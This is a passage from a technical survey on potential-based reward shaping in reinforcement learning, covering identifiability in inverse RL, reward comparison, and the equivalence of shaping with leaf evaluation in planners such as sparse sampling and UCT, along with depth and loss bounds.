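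Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the mistake. Φ₀ is the right correction only for the first state and action the agent meets. At time t the agent has to add back the current value, Φₜ(s, a), which is generally not 0. The mistake could have been suspected from the method's other aim, which is to make the shaping bonus match an arbitrary bonus on average. An agent that receives such a bonus and corrects for nothing is solving the task with the arbitrary bonus added, which is what potentials were meant to prevent.

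Harutyunyan and colleagues had tested the method only with good advice, so the fault didn't show. Behboudian and colleagues tested it with bad advice on a two-by-two grid, with a reward of 1 at the goal and a bonus of 1 for moves away from it. Over 50 runs, the uncorrected agent failed to settle on the shortest route, and more exploration didn't help. With the correction Φₜ, it found the route. However, the corrected agent learned more slowly from good advice than an agent with no advice. Good advice drives Φ further and further below 0, so the potential that the agent adds back when it chooses an action is lower than the potential that produced its earlier bonuses. This biases the agent against the recommended actions.

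Their alternative doesn't change the rewards. The agent learns its ordinary values, adds a term for the advice only when it picks an action, and shrinks that term to zero over a set number of episodes, so the advice can't affect the final policy. With good advice, this agent learned faster than the unadvised one on the 20 × 20 grid and the pole-balancing task, and it recovered from bad advice on the small grid. The comparison somewhat favors this agent, however, because the experimenters tuned how long the advice lasted. On the small grid, they settled on 5 episodes for the bad advice and 50 for the good. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good can't tune the duration this way.

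### A bonus with the wrong discount

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines potential-based shaping relative to a given discount factor, and the qualification matters. Suppose the designer computes the bonus with a discount g while the agent plans with γ. Then

gΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (g − γ)Φ(s′).

The part in square brackets doesn't change the ordering of policies. The rest is an ordinary reward for reaching a high-potential state if g is above γ, and a penalty if g is below γ.

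Practitioners sometimes skip the discount, which amounts to setting g = 1 (Parr, 2024, *Shaping*). This leaves the extra term derived earlier for that case. On an endless path, the term's weights add up to 1, so it is a weighted average of the potentials along the way. It can therefore change the gap between two policies by no more than the difference between the highest and lowest potentials. A designer can safely skip the discount if that difference is smaller than the gaps that matter. In the earlier example where the agent waited forever in B, the potentials ranged over 11 points and only 10 were at stake.

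Other mismatches can do more damage. In general, the leftover is (g − γ)/(1 − γ) times the same average. For an agent with γ = 0.99, a bonus computed with g = 0.9 leaves −9 times the average potential, so the agent has a strong incentive to avoid the states the designer thought most promising.

### What behaviour can reveal about rewards

The theorem implies a limit on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes an agent's behaviour and tries to infer the reward function behind it. If shaping leaves the behaviour unchanged, the program cannot distinguish a reward function from its shaped versions, however much behaviour it observes.

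Skalse and colleagues determined the extent of this ambiguity for different kinds of data, assuming the observer has unlimited data. In the table, a whole trajectory begins in a possible start state and continues until the task ends, or forever. A fragment can begin in any state and stop after any number of steps.

| What the observer learns | Does it reveal shaping? |
|---|---|
| Action values, Qπ or Q* | Yes |
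| An optimal policy | No |
| A policy that favours better actions but sometimes picks worse ones (the two standard models) | No |
| Exact returns of whole trajectories | Only if Φ is not 0 in some start state |
| Noisy choices between whole trajectories | Only if Φ differs between start states |
| Choices between lotteries over whole trajectories | Only if Φ differs between start states |
| Noisy choices between fragments | Yes |

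The third row holds because shaping doesn't change advantages. One standard model of an imperfect agent, the Boltzmann-rational policy, picks action a with a probability proportional to exp(βA*(s, a)), where A* is the advantage under the best policy and β sets how strongly the agent favours good actions. At S, going right has an advantage 8 higher than going left, so with β = 0.5 the agent goes right about 55 times as often as left. Shaping doesn't change that difference in advantage, so the ratio stays the same.

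*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a change in reward shifts the returns of all trajectories from a state s by the same constant k if and only if the change is potential-based shaping with Φ(s) = −k. Someone can detect this shift by looking at the returns themselves, but not by only comparing trajectories that start in the same state.

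Fragments reveal more because they can end before the potentials cancel. In a single step from S in the four-state task, moving to A earns 1 and moving to B earns 0, so a judge who adds up the rewards prefers A. With the bonus for Φ = V*, the moves earn −8 and 0, and the judge prefers B. Noise in the judge's choices helps the observer. Skalse and colleagues use a model in which the judge errs more often when two returns are close, so the error rate reveals the size of the difference as well as its sign. They caution that this relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data.

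### When the ambiguity matters

For many purposes an observer does not need to know Φ. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* concludes that any reward function that fits the demonstrations of a Boltzmann-rational agent ranks all policies correctly in that environment. The demonstrations determine the reward function up to shaping and S′-redistribution, and both keep the ordering of policies. This conclusion assumes that the model of the agent is right. Demonstrations by a perfect agent identify the best policies but leave the order of the others largely undetermined.

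The two kinds of ambiguity have different effects when someone moves the learned reward to a new environment. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) treats a reward and its shaped versions as equivalent even if the transition probabilities change, because the invariance theorem does not depend on them. Rewards that differ by S′-redistribution may not stay equivalent after such a change, as the slippery floor example showed. For rewards that depend on the next state, Skalse and colleagues proved that a reward function that fits the old data perfectly can give an action any expected reward wherever the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old ones.

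Watching the same agent in several environments can therefore reduce the second ambiguity but not the first, with two exceptions. A change in the agent's discount would expose the shaping, for the reason given above. Limited look-ahead can also expose it, because a planner that stops early can behave differently under two rewards that would lead an unlimited planner to behave the same way.

Any of the shaped versions can be used, so one can pick a convenient one. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* does this to make learned rewards easier for people to read. It represents Φ by a neural network and adjusts the network to minimise a measure of how hard the shaped reward is to understand. The learned reward function can be a black box.

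### Comparing two reward functions

Shaping also makes it hard to judge how similar two reward functions are. In the four-state task, the original rewards for S to A, S to B and B to G are 1, 0 and 10. After shaping with V*, they are −8, 0 and 0. Compared number by number, these look like rewards for two different tasks, although the ordering of all policies is the same in both.

The remedy is to convert each reward function to a standard form before comparing them. Jenner and colleagues devised a rule for picking a single representative from all the shaped versions of a reward. The standard forms in *STARC* (2023) also remove S′-redistribution, so two reward functions have the same form exactly when they differ only by shaping and S′-redistribution. One way to build such a form is to fix a policy π and replace each reward with the action's advantage under π. If π goes left or right with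 equal probability in S, then Vπ(S) is 5, and the advantages are 1 − 5 = −4 for going left, 9 − 5 = 4 for going right, and 0 for the only action in B. With the shaped rewards, Vπ(S) is −4, and the advantages are again −8 + 4 = −4, 0 + 4 = 4, and 0.

Dividing each standard form by its size removes the effect of positive scaling. The distance between two reward functions can then be defined as the distance between their scaled forms, which is 0 exactly when both reward functions rank all policies in the same order. This distance depends on the transition probabilities and γ, so two reward functions at distance 0 in one environment may be far apart in another.

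## Why is shaping the same as scoring the leaves of the search?

When a planner stops after H steps, its shaped return still contains the end term γᴴΦ(s_H), and a leaf evaluation adds a term of the same form. Sorg and colleagues stated this as a lemma about two kinds of planner. A leaf planner uses the task's own rewards and adds γᴴL(s_H) at each leaf. A shaped planner adds a potential-based bonus to every reward and nothing at the leaves. For every leaf planner there is an effectively equivalent shaped planner, and vice versa.

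### The lemma

Take any leaf evaluation L and use it as the potential, so that Φ = L. In the telescoping sum for a trajectory of H steps, the truncated return and the end term γᴴL(s_H) together make up the leaf-evaluated return. Only −L(s₀) is left over, so

shaped return = leaf-evaluated return − L(s₀).

Conversely, any potential Φ can be used as the leaf evaluation, and the same equation then holds with Φ in place of L. It holds for every trajectory and every finite H, and L(s₀) is the same for all the plans the planner compares. Sorg's dissertation, *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011), extends the result from trajectories to policies, whose values are averages over trajectories.

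Sorg and colleagues write that the analysis closest to theirs is in Asmuth, Littman and Zinkov's *Potential-Based Shaping in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2008). Grześ describes the sum in that work as an infinite-horizon sum, in which the end term has vanished. The lemma is about the end term that remains when the horizon is finite. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) calls this term's effect on learning a bias, but for a planner the term stands in for the rewards beyond the edge of the search.

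The equation still holds when leaves lie at different depths, as long as the leaf planner discounts the score of a leaf at depth n by γⁿ. However, adding a constant c to every potential can then change which branch the shaped planner prefers, because it changes the shaped return of an n-step branch by (γⁿ − 1)c. With γ = 0.9 and c = 10, a two-step branch loses 1.9 and a five-step branch loses about 4.1. Adding c to L changes the leaf planner's preferences in the same way, so the two planners still agree.

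### Looking one step ahead

In the four-state task, the agent in S can go left to A for a reward of 1, or right to B, which is one move away from the reward of 10. Suppose the planner looks only one step ahead, again with γ = 0.9. Let Φ = L = V*, which is 9 at S, 10 at B and 0 at A.

| Action in S | Plain return | Leaf-evaluated return | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 9 = −8 |
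| Right | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 |

A planner with plain rewards wrongly goes left. The leaf planner and the shaped planner both go right, which each scores 8 higher than left. The two planners' returns differ by V*(S) = 9 for each action. *Reward Shaping for Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2015) shows that in any task, if Φ = V*, an agent that considers only the expected shaped reward of its next action behaves optimally.

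The score at B could be much less accurate and still lead to the correct choice. If L(A) = 0, any L(B) above about 1.11 is enough. With a lower score, both planners choose wrongly by the same margin. For example, with the poor potentials used earlier, 2 at S and −4 at B, the leaf planner values going right at −3.6 and going left at 1, while the shaped planner values them at −5.6 and −1. Both planners go left, by a margin of 4.6.

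### A proof that follows the planner's own steps

Planners generally work backwards from the leaves instead of comparing the totals of whole trajectories. The equivalence also follows directly from this procedure.

Let Vₖ(s) be the value that the leaf planner computes for state s with k steps left. It starts from the final values V₀(s) = Φ(s). Let Wₖ(s) be the corresponding value for the shaped planner, which starts from W₀(s) = 0. The claim is that

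Wₖ(s) = Vₖ(s) − Φ(s)

for every state and every k. With no steps left this is true, since 0 = Φ(s) − Φ(s). Now suppose it is true with k − 1 steps left. Then, with each maximum taken over the actions available in s,

Wₖ(s) = max E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γWₖ₋₁(s′)]

= max E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γVₖ₋₁(s′) − γΦ(s′)]

= max E[R + γVₖ₋₁(s′)] − Φ(s)

= Vₖ(s) − Φ(s).

The bonus adds γΦ(s′), which cancels the γΦ(s′) subtracted from the next state's discounted value. Only −Φ(s) remains, and it is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect which one is best. Klassen's proof from the Bellman equation uses the same cancellation, but it is valid only if that equation has a single solution. Here the planner works upwards from known final values, so the argument also holds for γ = 1.

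This proof shows that the planners agree at every node of the tree, including nodes they would reach only by bad luck. It also covers games where an opponent moves at some nodes. The planner takes a minimum at those nodes instead of a maximum, and Φ(s) drops out in the same way.

The same steps show that a shaped planner starting from any final values X(s), instead of 0, behaves like a planner with plain rewards starting from X(s) + Φ(s). A designer who shapes the rewards with Φ and also scores the leaves with Φ counts Φ twice, as if the leaf evaluation were 2Φ. Final values of −Φ cancel the shaping.

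Kim and colleagues found this cancellation in a planner that stores upper and lower bounds on each leaf's value. The planner repeatedly follows the actions with the highest upper bounds down the tree and expands the leaf that contributes most to the uncertainty at the root. Shaping lowers every optimal value by Φ(s), so it seems natural to lower both initial bounds by the same amount. Kim and colleagues proved that the planner then expands exactly the same leaves as it would without shaping.

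To make shaping guide the search, they lowered the lower bound by Φ(s) but lowered the upper bound everywhere by Φ_min, the smallest potential. By the general rule, this is equivalent to using plain rewards and raising each leaf's upper bound by Φ(s) − Φ_min. The planner therefore spends more effort on states with high potentials. It picks its final action by the lower bounds, which still match, so for a given tree shaping doesn't change the final choice.

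### Why V* is the ideal score

Suppose a planner knows the correct transition probabilities and computes every expectation exactly. If it scores the leaves with V*, then with one step left it computes max E[R + γV*(s′)], which equals V*(s) by the Bellman equation. The same happens at every earlier step, so the values at the root are correct at any search depth, and looking ten steps ahead gives no better decisions than looking one step ahead. Sorg and colleagues conclude that for this kind of planner no redesigned reward function can do better than the best leaf evaluation.

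Searching deeper reduces the effect of errors in the leaf scores. If L is never wrong by more than ε, each step back towards the root multiplies the largest possible error by at most γ, so the values at the root are wrong by at most γᴴε. With γ = 0.9, an error of 10 at the leaves causes an error of at most 9 at the root if the planner looks one step ahead, and at most about 3.5 if it looks ten steps ahead.

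V* is no longer the ideal leaf score if the planner's model is wrong. Suppose going right from S actually leads to A nine times in ten and to B otherwise, while the model predicts that it always leads to B. Going right is then worth only 0.9 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.9, less than the 1 for going left. Even with correct scores of 10 at B and 0 at A, the planner values going right at 0.9 × 10 = 9 and chooses it, because it weights B's score by a probability of 1 instead of 0.1.

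The other condition is that the planner computes its expectations exactly. Sorg's dissertation points out that V* depends on the environment and the task's rewards, but not on how the planner works. If the planner estimates its expectations from samples, it makes errors above the leaves that V* wasn't designed to correct, and another leaf evaluation may lead to better decisions.

### Which planners behave identically?

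Sorg and colleagues warn that the lemma is about preferences and doesn't guarantee that every approximate planner will behave the same with shaping as with leaf scoring. They say the match "can easily be shown" for the three planners they use, but they don't give the proofs. The checks below are derivations from each planner's published rules.

In each case, a shaped planner behaves identically to a leaf planner that uses L = Φ and the same random numbers if two conditions hold. At any node, the two planners' values must differ by the same amount, Φ(s), for every action, and adding the same amount to every action's value must not change which action the selection rule picks.

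**Exact finite-depth search** works through the full tree, as in the backward proof. All action values at a node s fall by the same amount, Φ(s), so the same action still has the highest value.

**Sparse sampling.** The full tree becomes too large to search when an action can lead to very many states. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2001) replaces the full set of outcomes with a small sample. The planner needs only a simulator that, given a state and an action, returns a reward and a random next state. It calls the simulator C times for each action at the root, then does the same from every sampled state, down to depth H. It then sets the values of the leaves to 0 and works backwards. The value of an action is its reward plus γ times the average value of the C sampled next states, and the value of a state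 is that of its best action.

With k actions, the running time grows as (kC)ᴴ, regardless of how many states the environment has. For two actions and C = 3, the tree has 6 branches after one step and 36 after two. Kearns and colleagues mention that an estimate of the value function can replace the zeros at the leaves, which turns their algorithm into a leaf planner.

The match is exact for each sampled tree. Kearns and colleagues point out that the tree can be treated as its own small Markov decision process, in which an action leads to each of its C sampled states with equal probability. The backward proof therefore applies to it. The rewards don't influence which states the simulator returns, so both planners can draw the same tree.

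The two planners therefore make the same mistakes. One example is the version of the four-state task in which going right from S slips to A with probability 0.2, with the same potentials as before, C = 2 and H = 1. In one run in 25, both samples of going right slip. The leaf planner then values going right at 0 and going left at 1, and the shaped planner values them at −9 and −8. Both planners go left, although going right is better on average.

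The planner has to add the shaping bonus separately for each sample, because the bonus depends on the next state. The pseudocode in Sorg's dissertation handles rewards this way. The pseudocode of Kearns and colleagues instead adds the reward once per action, outside the average, because their rewards depend only on the state and the action. If a programmer adds the expected bonus, computed from the true probabilities, shaping no longer matches scoring the leaves. In the unlucky run above, the expected bonus for going right is 0.9 × 8 − 9 = −1.8. This is higher than −8, so the planner goes right. It does better because it uses the true probabilities, which the other two planners don't have.

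**UCT.** Sparse sampling spends as much time on hopeless actions as on promising ones. In UCT, which Kocsis and Szepesvári introduced in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, the planner concentrates on the promising ones. It simulates one trajectory after another from the current state. For each state s, action a and depth d, it records how often it has tried the action, n(s, a, d), and the average return it received from that point onwards, Q(s, a, d). When a later trajectory reaches s at depth d, the planner picks the action with the highest value of

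Q(s, a, d) + c√(ln n(s, d) / n(s, a, d)),

where n(s, d) is the number of visits to s at that depth. The square root is large for actions that the planner has rarely tried, and the constant c sets how much this matters. The rule comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines without wasting too many coins on the others. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that, as the number of trajectories grows, the probability of choosing a wrong action at the root goes to zero.

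On any trajectory through s, the bonuses from s onwards add up to the discounted leaf potential minus Φ(s). The shaped planner's average for each action in s is therefore lower than the leaf planner's by Φ(s). The square root contains only counts, so shaping doesn't change it directly. Neither planner has any statistics at the start, so with the same random numbers they simulate the same first trajectory. Their counts are then equal, and their averages in each state differ by the same amount for every action, so they choose the same actions on the next trajectory and, by the same argument, on all later ones.

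Suppose the planner looks one step ahead in the original four-state task, with c = 1 and Φ = V*. After ten trajectories, it has gone left once and right nine times. The leaf planner's scores are 1 + 1.52 = 2.52 for left and 9 + 0.51 = 9.51 for right. The shaped planner's scores are −6.48 for left and 0.51 for right. Both planners score right 6.99 higher than left.

Kocsis and Szepesvári tested UCT with a leaf evaluation on a sailing task, in which a boat has to cross a grid in changing winds. Their leaf evaluation was V* multiplied in each state by a random factor between 0.9 and 1.1. They also cut off trajectories at random depths, with a probability that depended on how often the planner had visited the state. Shaping would still match leaf evaluation with these cutoffs, because the equation holds for each branch at its own length and the two planners have equal visit counts.

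**Softmax choice.** In their experiments, Sorg and colleagues had the agent choose its real actions with probabilities proportional to exp(τQ(s, a)), where τ corresponds to β in the Boltzmann-rational policy. Shifting every action's value by −Φ(s) multiplies all these exponentials by exp(−τΦ(s)), which cancels when the agent divides by their sum. This cancellation depends on the exponential. If the agent chose in proportion to the values themselves, the leaf planner would go left 10% of the time with values of 1 and 9, but the shaped planner's values of −8 and 0 wouldn't give usable probabilities.

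### What breaks the match

Shaping and scoring the leaves may not be equivalent when a planner compares a value with a number that doesn't shift with it. The following cases are also derivations, and any of them may occur in practical search programs.

One such number is a default value for untried actions. Kocsis and Szepesvári say only that the program must avoid dividing by zero when an action's count is 0, and leave the method to the programmer. Sorg's version tries every action once, in random order, before it applies the formula, so it never compares an untried action with a tried one. His program for the board game Othello stores values of 0 for positions it hasn't yet added to the tree, but the same rule makes these zeros harmless.

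Suppose instead that the program gives untried actions a value of 0 and compares them directly with the others. After one try of going left, the leaf planner compares 1 with 0 and goes left again, while the shaped planner compares −8 with 0 and tries going right. To make the two planners match again, the program has to lower the shaped planner's default by Φ(S), to −9. The starting values of an agent that learns by trial and error need the same correction.

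Rescaling can also cause a mismatch. In UCT, the right value of c depends on the size of the returns. The convergence proof assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and multiplies the exploration term by the planning depth. For the sailing task, Kocsis and Szepesvári multiplied it by 10 and advised that this factor be an upper bound on the total reward. A programmer may prefer to keep c fixed and rescale all the values in the tree to between 0 and 1.

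In the four-state task with H = 2 and Φ = V*, the leaf planner's action values are 1 and 9 in S, 10 in B and 0 in A, a range of 10. After rescaling, the gap between left and right in S is 0.8. The shaped planner's values are −8 and 0 in S and 0 in both A and B, a range of 8, so the rescaled gap in S is 1. The same exploration term therefore has less influence in the shaped planner, which will try the worse action less often. The mismatch arises because the shift differs from state to state. If the program rescales the values at each node separately, the shift cancels.

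A fixed threshold for pruning (discarding unpromising branches to save time) has a similar effect. If a program drops every action with a value below −5, then in the one-step example the leaf planner keeps both actions, but the shaped planner drops going left. That does no harm, but if the designer had set Φ(S) to 20, the shaped values would be −19 and −11, and the program would drop both actions. A relative threshold avoids the problem. If the program drops any action more than 5 points worse than the best one at the same node, both planners drop the same actions.

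The last case is a branch where the task ends before the search does. In Kocsis and Szepesvári's pseudocode, the planner applies the evaluation function where it cuts off a trajectory, but gives a terminal state a value of 0. A leaf planner that follows this code ignores L in terminal states. The shaped planner still receives γΦ(s′) when it moves into such a state, unless Φ is 0 there.

In an example from Grześ, an agent in a state with potential 0 can end the task in two ways. One earns a reward of 0 and leads to a terminal state with potential 1,000. The other earns 100 and leads to a terminal state with potential 10. With γ = 0.9, the shaped returns are 900 and 109, so the shaped planner gives up the reward of 100. The leaf planner scores both terminal states as 0, so it correctly chooses the reward of 100.

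The designer can restore the match by applying Grześ's remedy, a final potential of 0, only in states where the task itself ends. This suits a task like Sorg's version of Othello, where the program receives a reward of 1 for winning and no further reward after the game ends. It would not suit Shannon's chess program, which has no separate reward for winning and accounts for checkmate only through the 200 points for the king in its leaf evaluation. An equivalent shaped planner therefore has to keep the potential of the final position.

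## Why can the same bonus change what a short-sighted planner does?

Shaping never changes how an agent with unlimited look-ahead ranks policies, but in the four-state task, shaping with Φ = V* makes a one-step planner go right instead of left. Both results follow from the same sum, and they differ because of its end term, γᴴΦ(s_H). When γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, this term vanishes for the unlimited agent. For a planner that stops after H steps, the term remains, and its size depends on where the actions lead. Shaping can therefore change how a limited planner ranks its options, and whether the new ranking is better depends on how good a guess Φ is.

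### A potential that misleads

In the four-state task, suppose the designer wrongly gives a potential of 20 to A, the state the agent reaches by going left and where it earns nothing more, and 0 to every other state. With γ = 0.9, the shaped return for going left is 1 + 20 × 0.9ᴴ at depth H. The shaped return for going right is 0 at depth 1 and 9 at every greater depth.

| Depth H | Left | Right | Planner's choice |
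|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 0 | Left |
| 2 | 17.2 | 9 | Left |
| 5 | 12.8 | 9 | Left |
| 8 | 9.6 | 9 | Left |
| 9 | 8.7 | 9 | Right |
| 20 | 3.4 | 9 | Right |

The planner chooses wrongly at depths 1 to 8 and loses 8 points each time. With plain rewards it would have chosen wrongly only at depth 1.

Looking further ahead helps because the later bonuses are negative and gradually cancel the first one. Moving from S to A earns a bonus of 0.9 × 20 − 0 = 18. Each further step in A earns 0.9 × 20 − 20 = −2. After discounting, these losses are 1.8, 1.62, 1.46 and so on, and they add up to exactly 18 if the agent stays forever. A planner that stops at depth 8 counts seven of them, a total of 9.4, so 8.6 of the first bonus remains, which slightly outweighs the 8-point advantage of going right. At depth 9, only 7.7 remains, so the planner goes right. The result would be the same if A led into a long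 corridor of worthless states with a potential of 20 each, because every step there also loses 2.

Without discounting (γ = 1), staying in A earns a bonus of 0, so the earlier bonus is never offset. Going left is therefore worth 21 at every depth and going right is worth at most 10, so searching deeper does not correct the error.

### How deep is deep enough?

The example is a case of a general condition. Take two policies that start in the same state, and let T₁ and T₂ be their expected truncated returns, with T₁ larger. The −Φ(s₀) terms cancel, so after shaping the first policy leads by

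T₁ − T₂ + γᴴ(E₁[Φ(s_H)] − E₂[Φ(s_H)]),

where E₁ and E₂ are averages under the two policies. At worst, the first policy always ends in a state with the lowest potential and the second in a state with the highest. The two policies therefore keep their order if

T₁ − T₂ > γᴴ(Φ_max − Φ_min).

In the example, the truncated returns differ by 8 from depth 2 onwards, and the highest and lowest potentials differ by 20, so the condition requires 0.9ᴴ to be below 0.4. This first happens at H = 9, which matches the table exactly because going left ends at the highest potential and going right ends at the lowest. In most tasks, the condition requires more depth than the planner needs. If two policies end in states with the same average potential, shaping can't reverse their ranking at any depth.

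A potential that meets this condition for every pair of policies can neither harm nor help the planner. Shaping with Φ = V* corrects the one-step planner only because the condition fails. Going left leads by 1 in truncated return, but the end term gives going right an advantage of 0.9 × 10 = 9. A designer who uses shaping to improve a short-sighted planner relies on such reversals.

Keeping the order of truncated returns is also of limited use if that order is wrong to begin with. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* therefore compares the shaped H-step returns with the full, endless returns. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max and potentials between 0 and Φ_max, two policies with values V₁ > V₂ keep their order if

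V₁ − V₂ > γᴴ(Φ_max + R_max/(1 − γ)).

The extra term covers the most that a policy could still earn after step H. In the four-state task the right-hand side is 0.9ᴴ × 120, which first falls below 8 at H = 26. A depth of 9 is enough in this task, where the last reward comes on the second step. The formula gives a larger depth because it has to allow for a policy that keeps earning 10 on every step beyond the horizon.

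The designer needs to know only the gap between the best and second-best policies to protect the best one, but protecting the whole ordering requires the smallest gap between any two policies of different value. No smallest gap exists if policies can be random. A policy that goes right half the time and one that goes right 50.1% of the time differ in value by 0.008, and other pairs differ by less. The guarantee is therefore useful only for a finite set of policies, such as those that always take the same action in the same state.

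Tasks with a single goal are easier. Suppose the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, where the run ends. Leaving out −Φ(s₀), a plan that gets there in n steps has a shaped return of

γⁿ⁻¹ + γⁿΦ(goal) = γⁿ(1/γ + Φ(goal)).

As long as Φ(goal) isn't negative, a shorter route to the goal is better with or without shaping. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* proves that shaping preserves the order of all policies that reach the goal within H steps. The proof assumes that no state has a higher potential than the goal. Without this assumption, a plan that never reaches the goal can score higher than one that does. With γ = 0.9, H = 5 and Φ(goal) = 0, reaching the goal on the fifth step is worth 0.66, while stopping in a state with a potential of 2 is worth 1.18.

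### How much can a wrong potential cost?

An agent that plans again after every step can repeat the same mistake indefinitely, so a small error in the leaf scores may become a large loss. A standard limit on that loss depends on ε, the largest difference between the leaf score and V* in any state. For a shaped planner, Φ takes the place of the leaf score.

Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, proved the limit for a planner that looks one step ahead with a correct model. Their argument starts from the state where the planner loses the most compared with the best policy. Call that loss M. Suppose the planner takes action b there, although a is best. The scores after b may be too high by ε and those after a too low by ε, and both errors count one step later. So b can be worse than a by at most 2γε, provided the agent acts perfectly from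 then on. It may not, but from the next state it can lose at most M, which counts as γM. Hence M ≤ 2γε + γM, which gives

M ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ).

Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018), in *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, supply what is needed to extend this to H steps. They note that an H-step planner chooses the same action as a one-step planner that scores the next states by searching H − 1 steps further. Since search shrinks leaf errors in the way described earlier, these scores are wrong by at most γᴴ⁻¹ε. Replacing ε with this smaller error gives

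loss ≤ 2γᴴε/(1 − γ).

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains the game-playing program AlphaZero in the same terms, with a neural network supplying the rough values that the tree search improves.

In a small example, the loss comes close to the one-step limit. An agent in state X can wait there, which earns 0, or move to state Y. Moving earns 1.7, and so does every later step in Y. With γ = 0.9, both states have an optimal value of 17. The designer's scores are each off by 1, at 18 for X and 16 for Y. A one-step planner values waiting at 0.9 × 18 = 16.2 and moving at 1.7 + 0.9 × 16 = 16.1, so it waits. It faces the same choice at every step, so it never moves and loses all 17 points, where the limit is 18.

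With these scores as potentials, the shaped planner receives a reward of −1.8 for each step of waiting. Moving gives −1.9 on the first step and 0.1 on every step after that. Waiting forever is worth −18 and moving is worth −1, but a one-step planner compares only −1.8 with −1.9, so it waits. A two-step planner values moving at once at 16.2 and waiting twice at 14.6, so it moves.

In other tasks the limit can be far too loose. With the potential of 20 at A, ε is 20 and the limit is 400 × 0.9ᴴ. The only possible mistake loses 8, so the limit guarantees the right choice once it falls below 8. This happens at depth 38, although depth 9 is enough.

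The limit is smaller for an agent that carries out its whole H-step plan before planning again. The same argument gives M ≤ 2γᴴε + γᴴM, so the loss is at most 2γᴴε/(1 − γᴴ). *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) proves this version. With γ = 0.9 and H = 5, the loss is at most 2.9ε, compared with 11.8ε for an agent that plans again after every step. Both figures are worst cases, so they don't prove that an agent should plan less often.

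The version with whole plans also has a term for errors in the model, which *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) writes out in full. The term depends on R_max, on the largest possible value, and on ε_m, which measures how far the model's transition probabilities are from the true ones. If the largest possible value is R_max/(1 − γ), the term equals 2γε_m R_max/(1 − γ)² at every depth. In this bound, deeper search reduces the damage from bad leaf scores but not from a bad model.

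Singh and Yee point out that ε is unknown in practice, because computing it requires V*. A designer can instead search one step from every state and record the largest difference between the result and the original score. Dividing that difference by 1 − γ gives an upper limit on ε. In the misleading example, the largest change is at S, from 0 to 19, so the upper limit is 190, while the true ε is 20.

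They also warn that an agent that loses only a little return may still fail the task completely. If a goal worth 100 is ten steps away and γ = 0.5, its value at the start is only about 0.2, so an agent that never reaches it loses only about 0.2 in return.

### When a trajectory really ends

In the misleading example, the agent stays in A and gradually loses the potential it gained. If the task ends when the agent arrives, it has no more steps in which to lose that potential. In Grześ's example of two ways to end a task, described earlier, the shaped returns are 1,000γ for the worthless ending and 100 + 10γ for the one that earns 100. Shaping therefore ranks the worthless ending higher whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Searching deeper doesn't change this, because both branches end after one move.

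Grześ solved the problem by setting the potential to 0 in the state where the trajectory ends. His conference slides list two earlier attempts. Ng and colleagues required moves out of a goal state to earn no bonus, which has no effect if the task stops there. In his 2010 thesis, Grześ set the bonus for the final move to 0, which only shifts the problem back by one state. If the agent can finish through a state with potential 1,000 or one with potential 10, it still gains that potential on arrival, and the final bonus of 0 doesn't take it away.

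Without discounting, giving all the end states the same potential C is enough, because every trajectory that ends receives the same extra amount. Discounting makes a positive C worth more the sooner the trajectory ends. Suppose γ = 0.9 and C = 100. Ending after one step with no reward is worth 90, while ending after three steps with a final reward of 10 is worth 8.1 + 72.9 = 81, so the agent gives up the reward to finish sooner.

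The same problem can create a new Nash equilibrium in a game with several players. In a two-move game from Grześ, the first player's opening move leads either to a safe result worth 9 to both players or to a second round, where each player gets 10 if their actions match and −10 if they don't. Ending at −10 is not an equilibrium, because the first player would do better with the safe result. But if the designer gives that end state a large enough potential (above 20 without discounting), both players prefer it to every other result, so neither has a reason to change strategy.

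### When only the search ends

Grześ applies his rule to any state where a trajectory stops, including those where UCT cuts off a simulation. When a task is over, V* is 0, so a potential of 0 is also the correct leaf score. But a cut-off ends only the simulation, so the state may still lead to reward and 0 may be the wrong score.

If the programmer sets the potential to 0 at every cut-off, the shaped return becomes the truncated return minus Φ(s₀), and the planner chooses as it would without shaping. This prevents the harm in the misleading example, where the planner goes right from depth 2 onward. It also removes the benefit of a good potential. With Φ = V* and H = 1, going left is worth 1 − 9 = −8 and going right is worth 0 − 9 = −9, so the planner wrongly goes left again.

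Setting the potential to 0 only where the task really ends lets the bonus keep helping a short-sighted planner. This rule would also have corrected the designer's mistake in the four-state task if the program had treated A as an ending, because Φ(A) would then have been 0. It wouldn't correct the same mistake in the long corridor, where the agent can still move.

Time limits on an agent's practice runs are harder to handle because they stop a run when the task could have continued. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* leaves the potentials at the ends of runs unchanged so that they still guide the agent. To avoid a biased result, a second learner uses the same experience with the original rewards. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* objects that this doubles the computation, and argues that its theorem makes the second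 learner unnecessary in tasks with a single goal. In ten trials on a grid of eight rooms, with runs of at most 70 steps, one learner with the potentials left in place did better than the two-learner method. This result supports using one learner for tasks of this kind, but not for tasks where an agent can collect rewards in many places.

### The limit theorem

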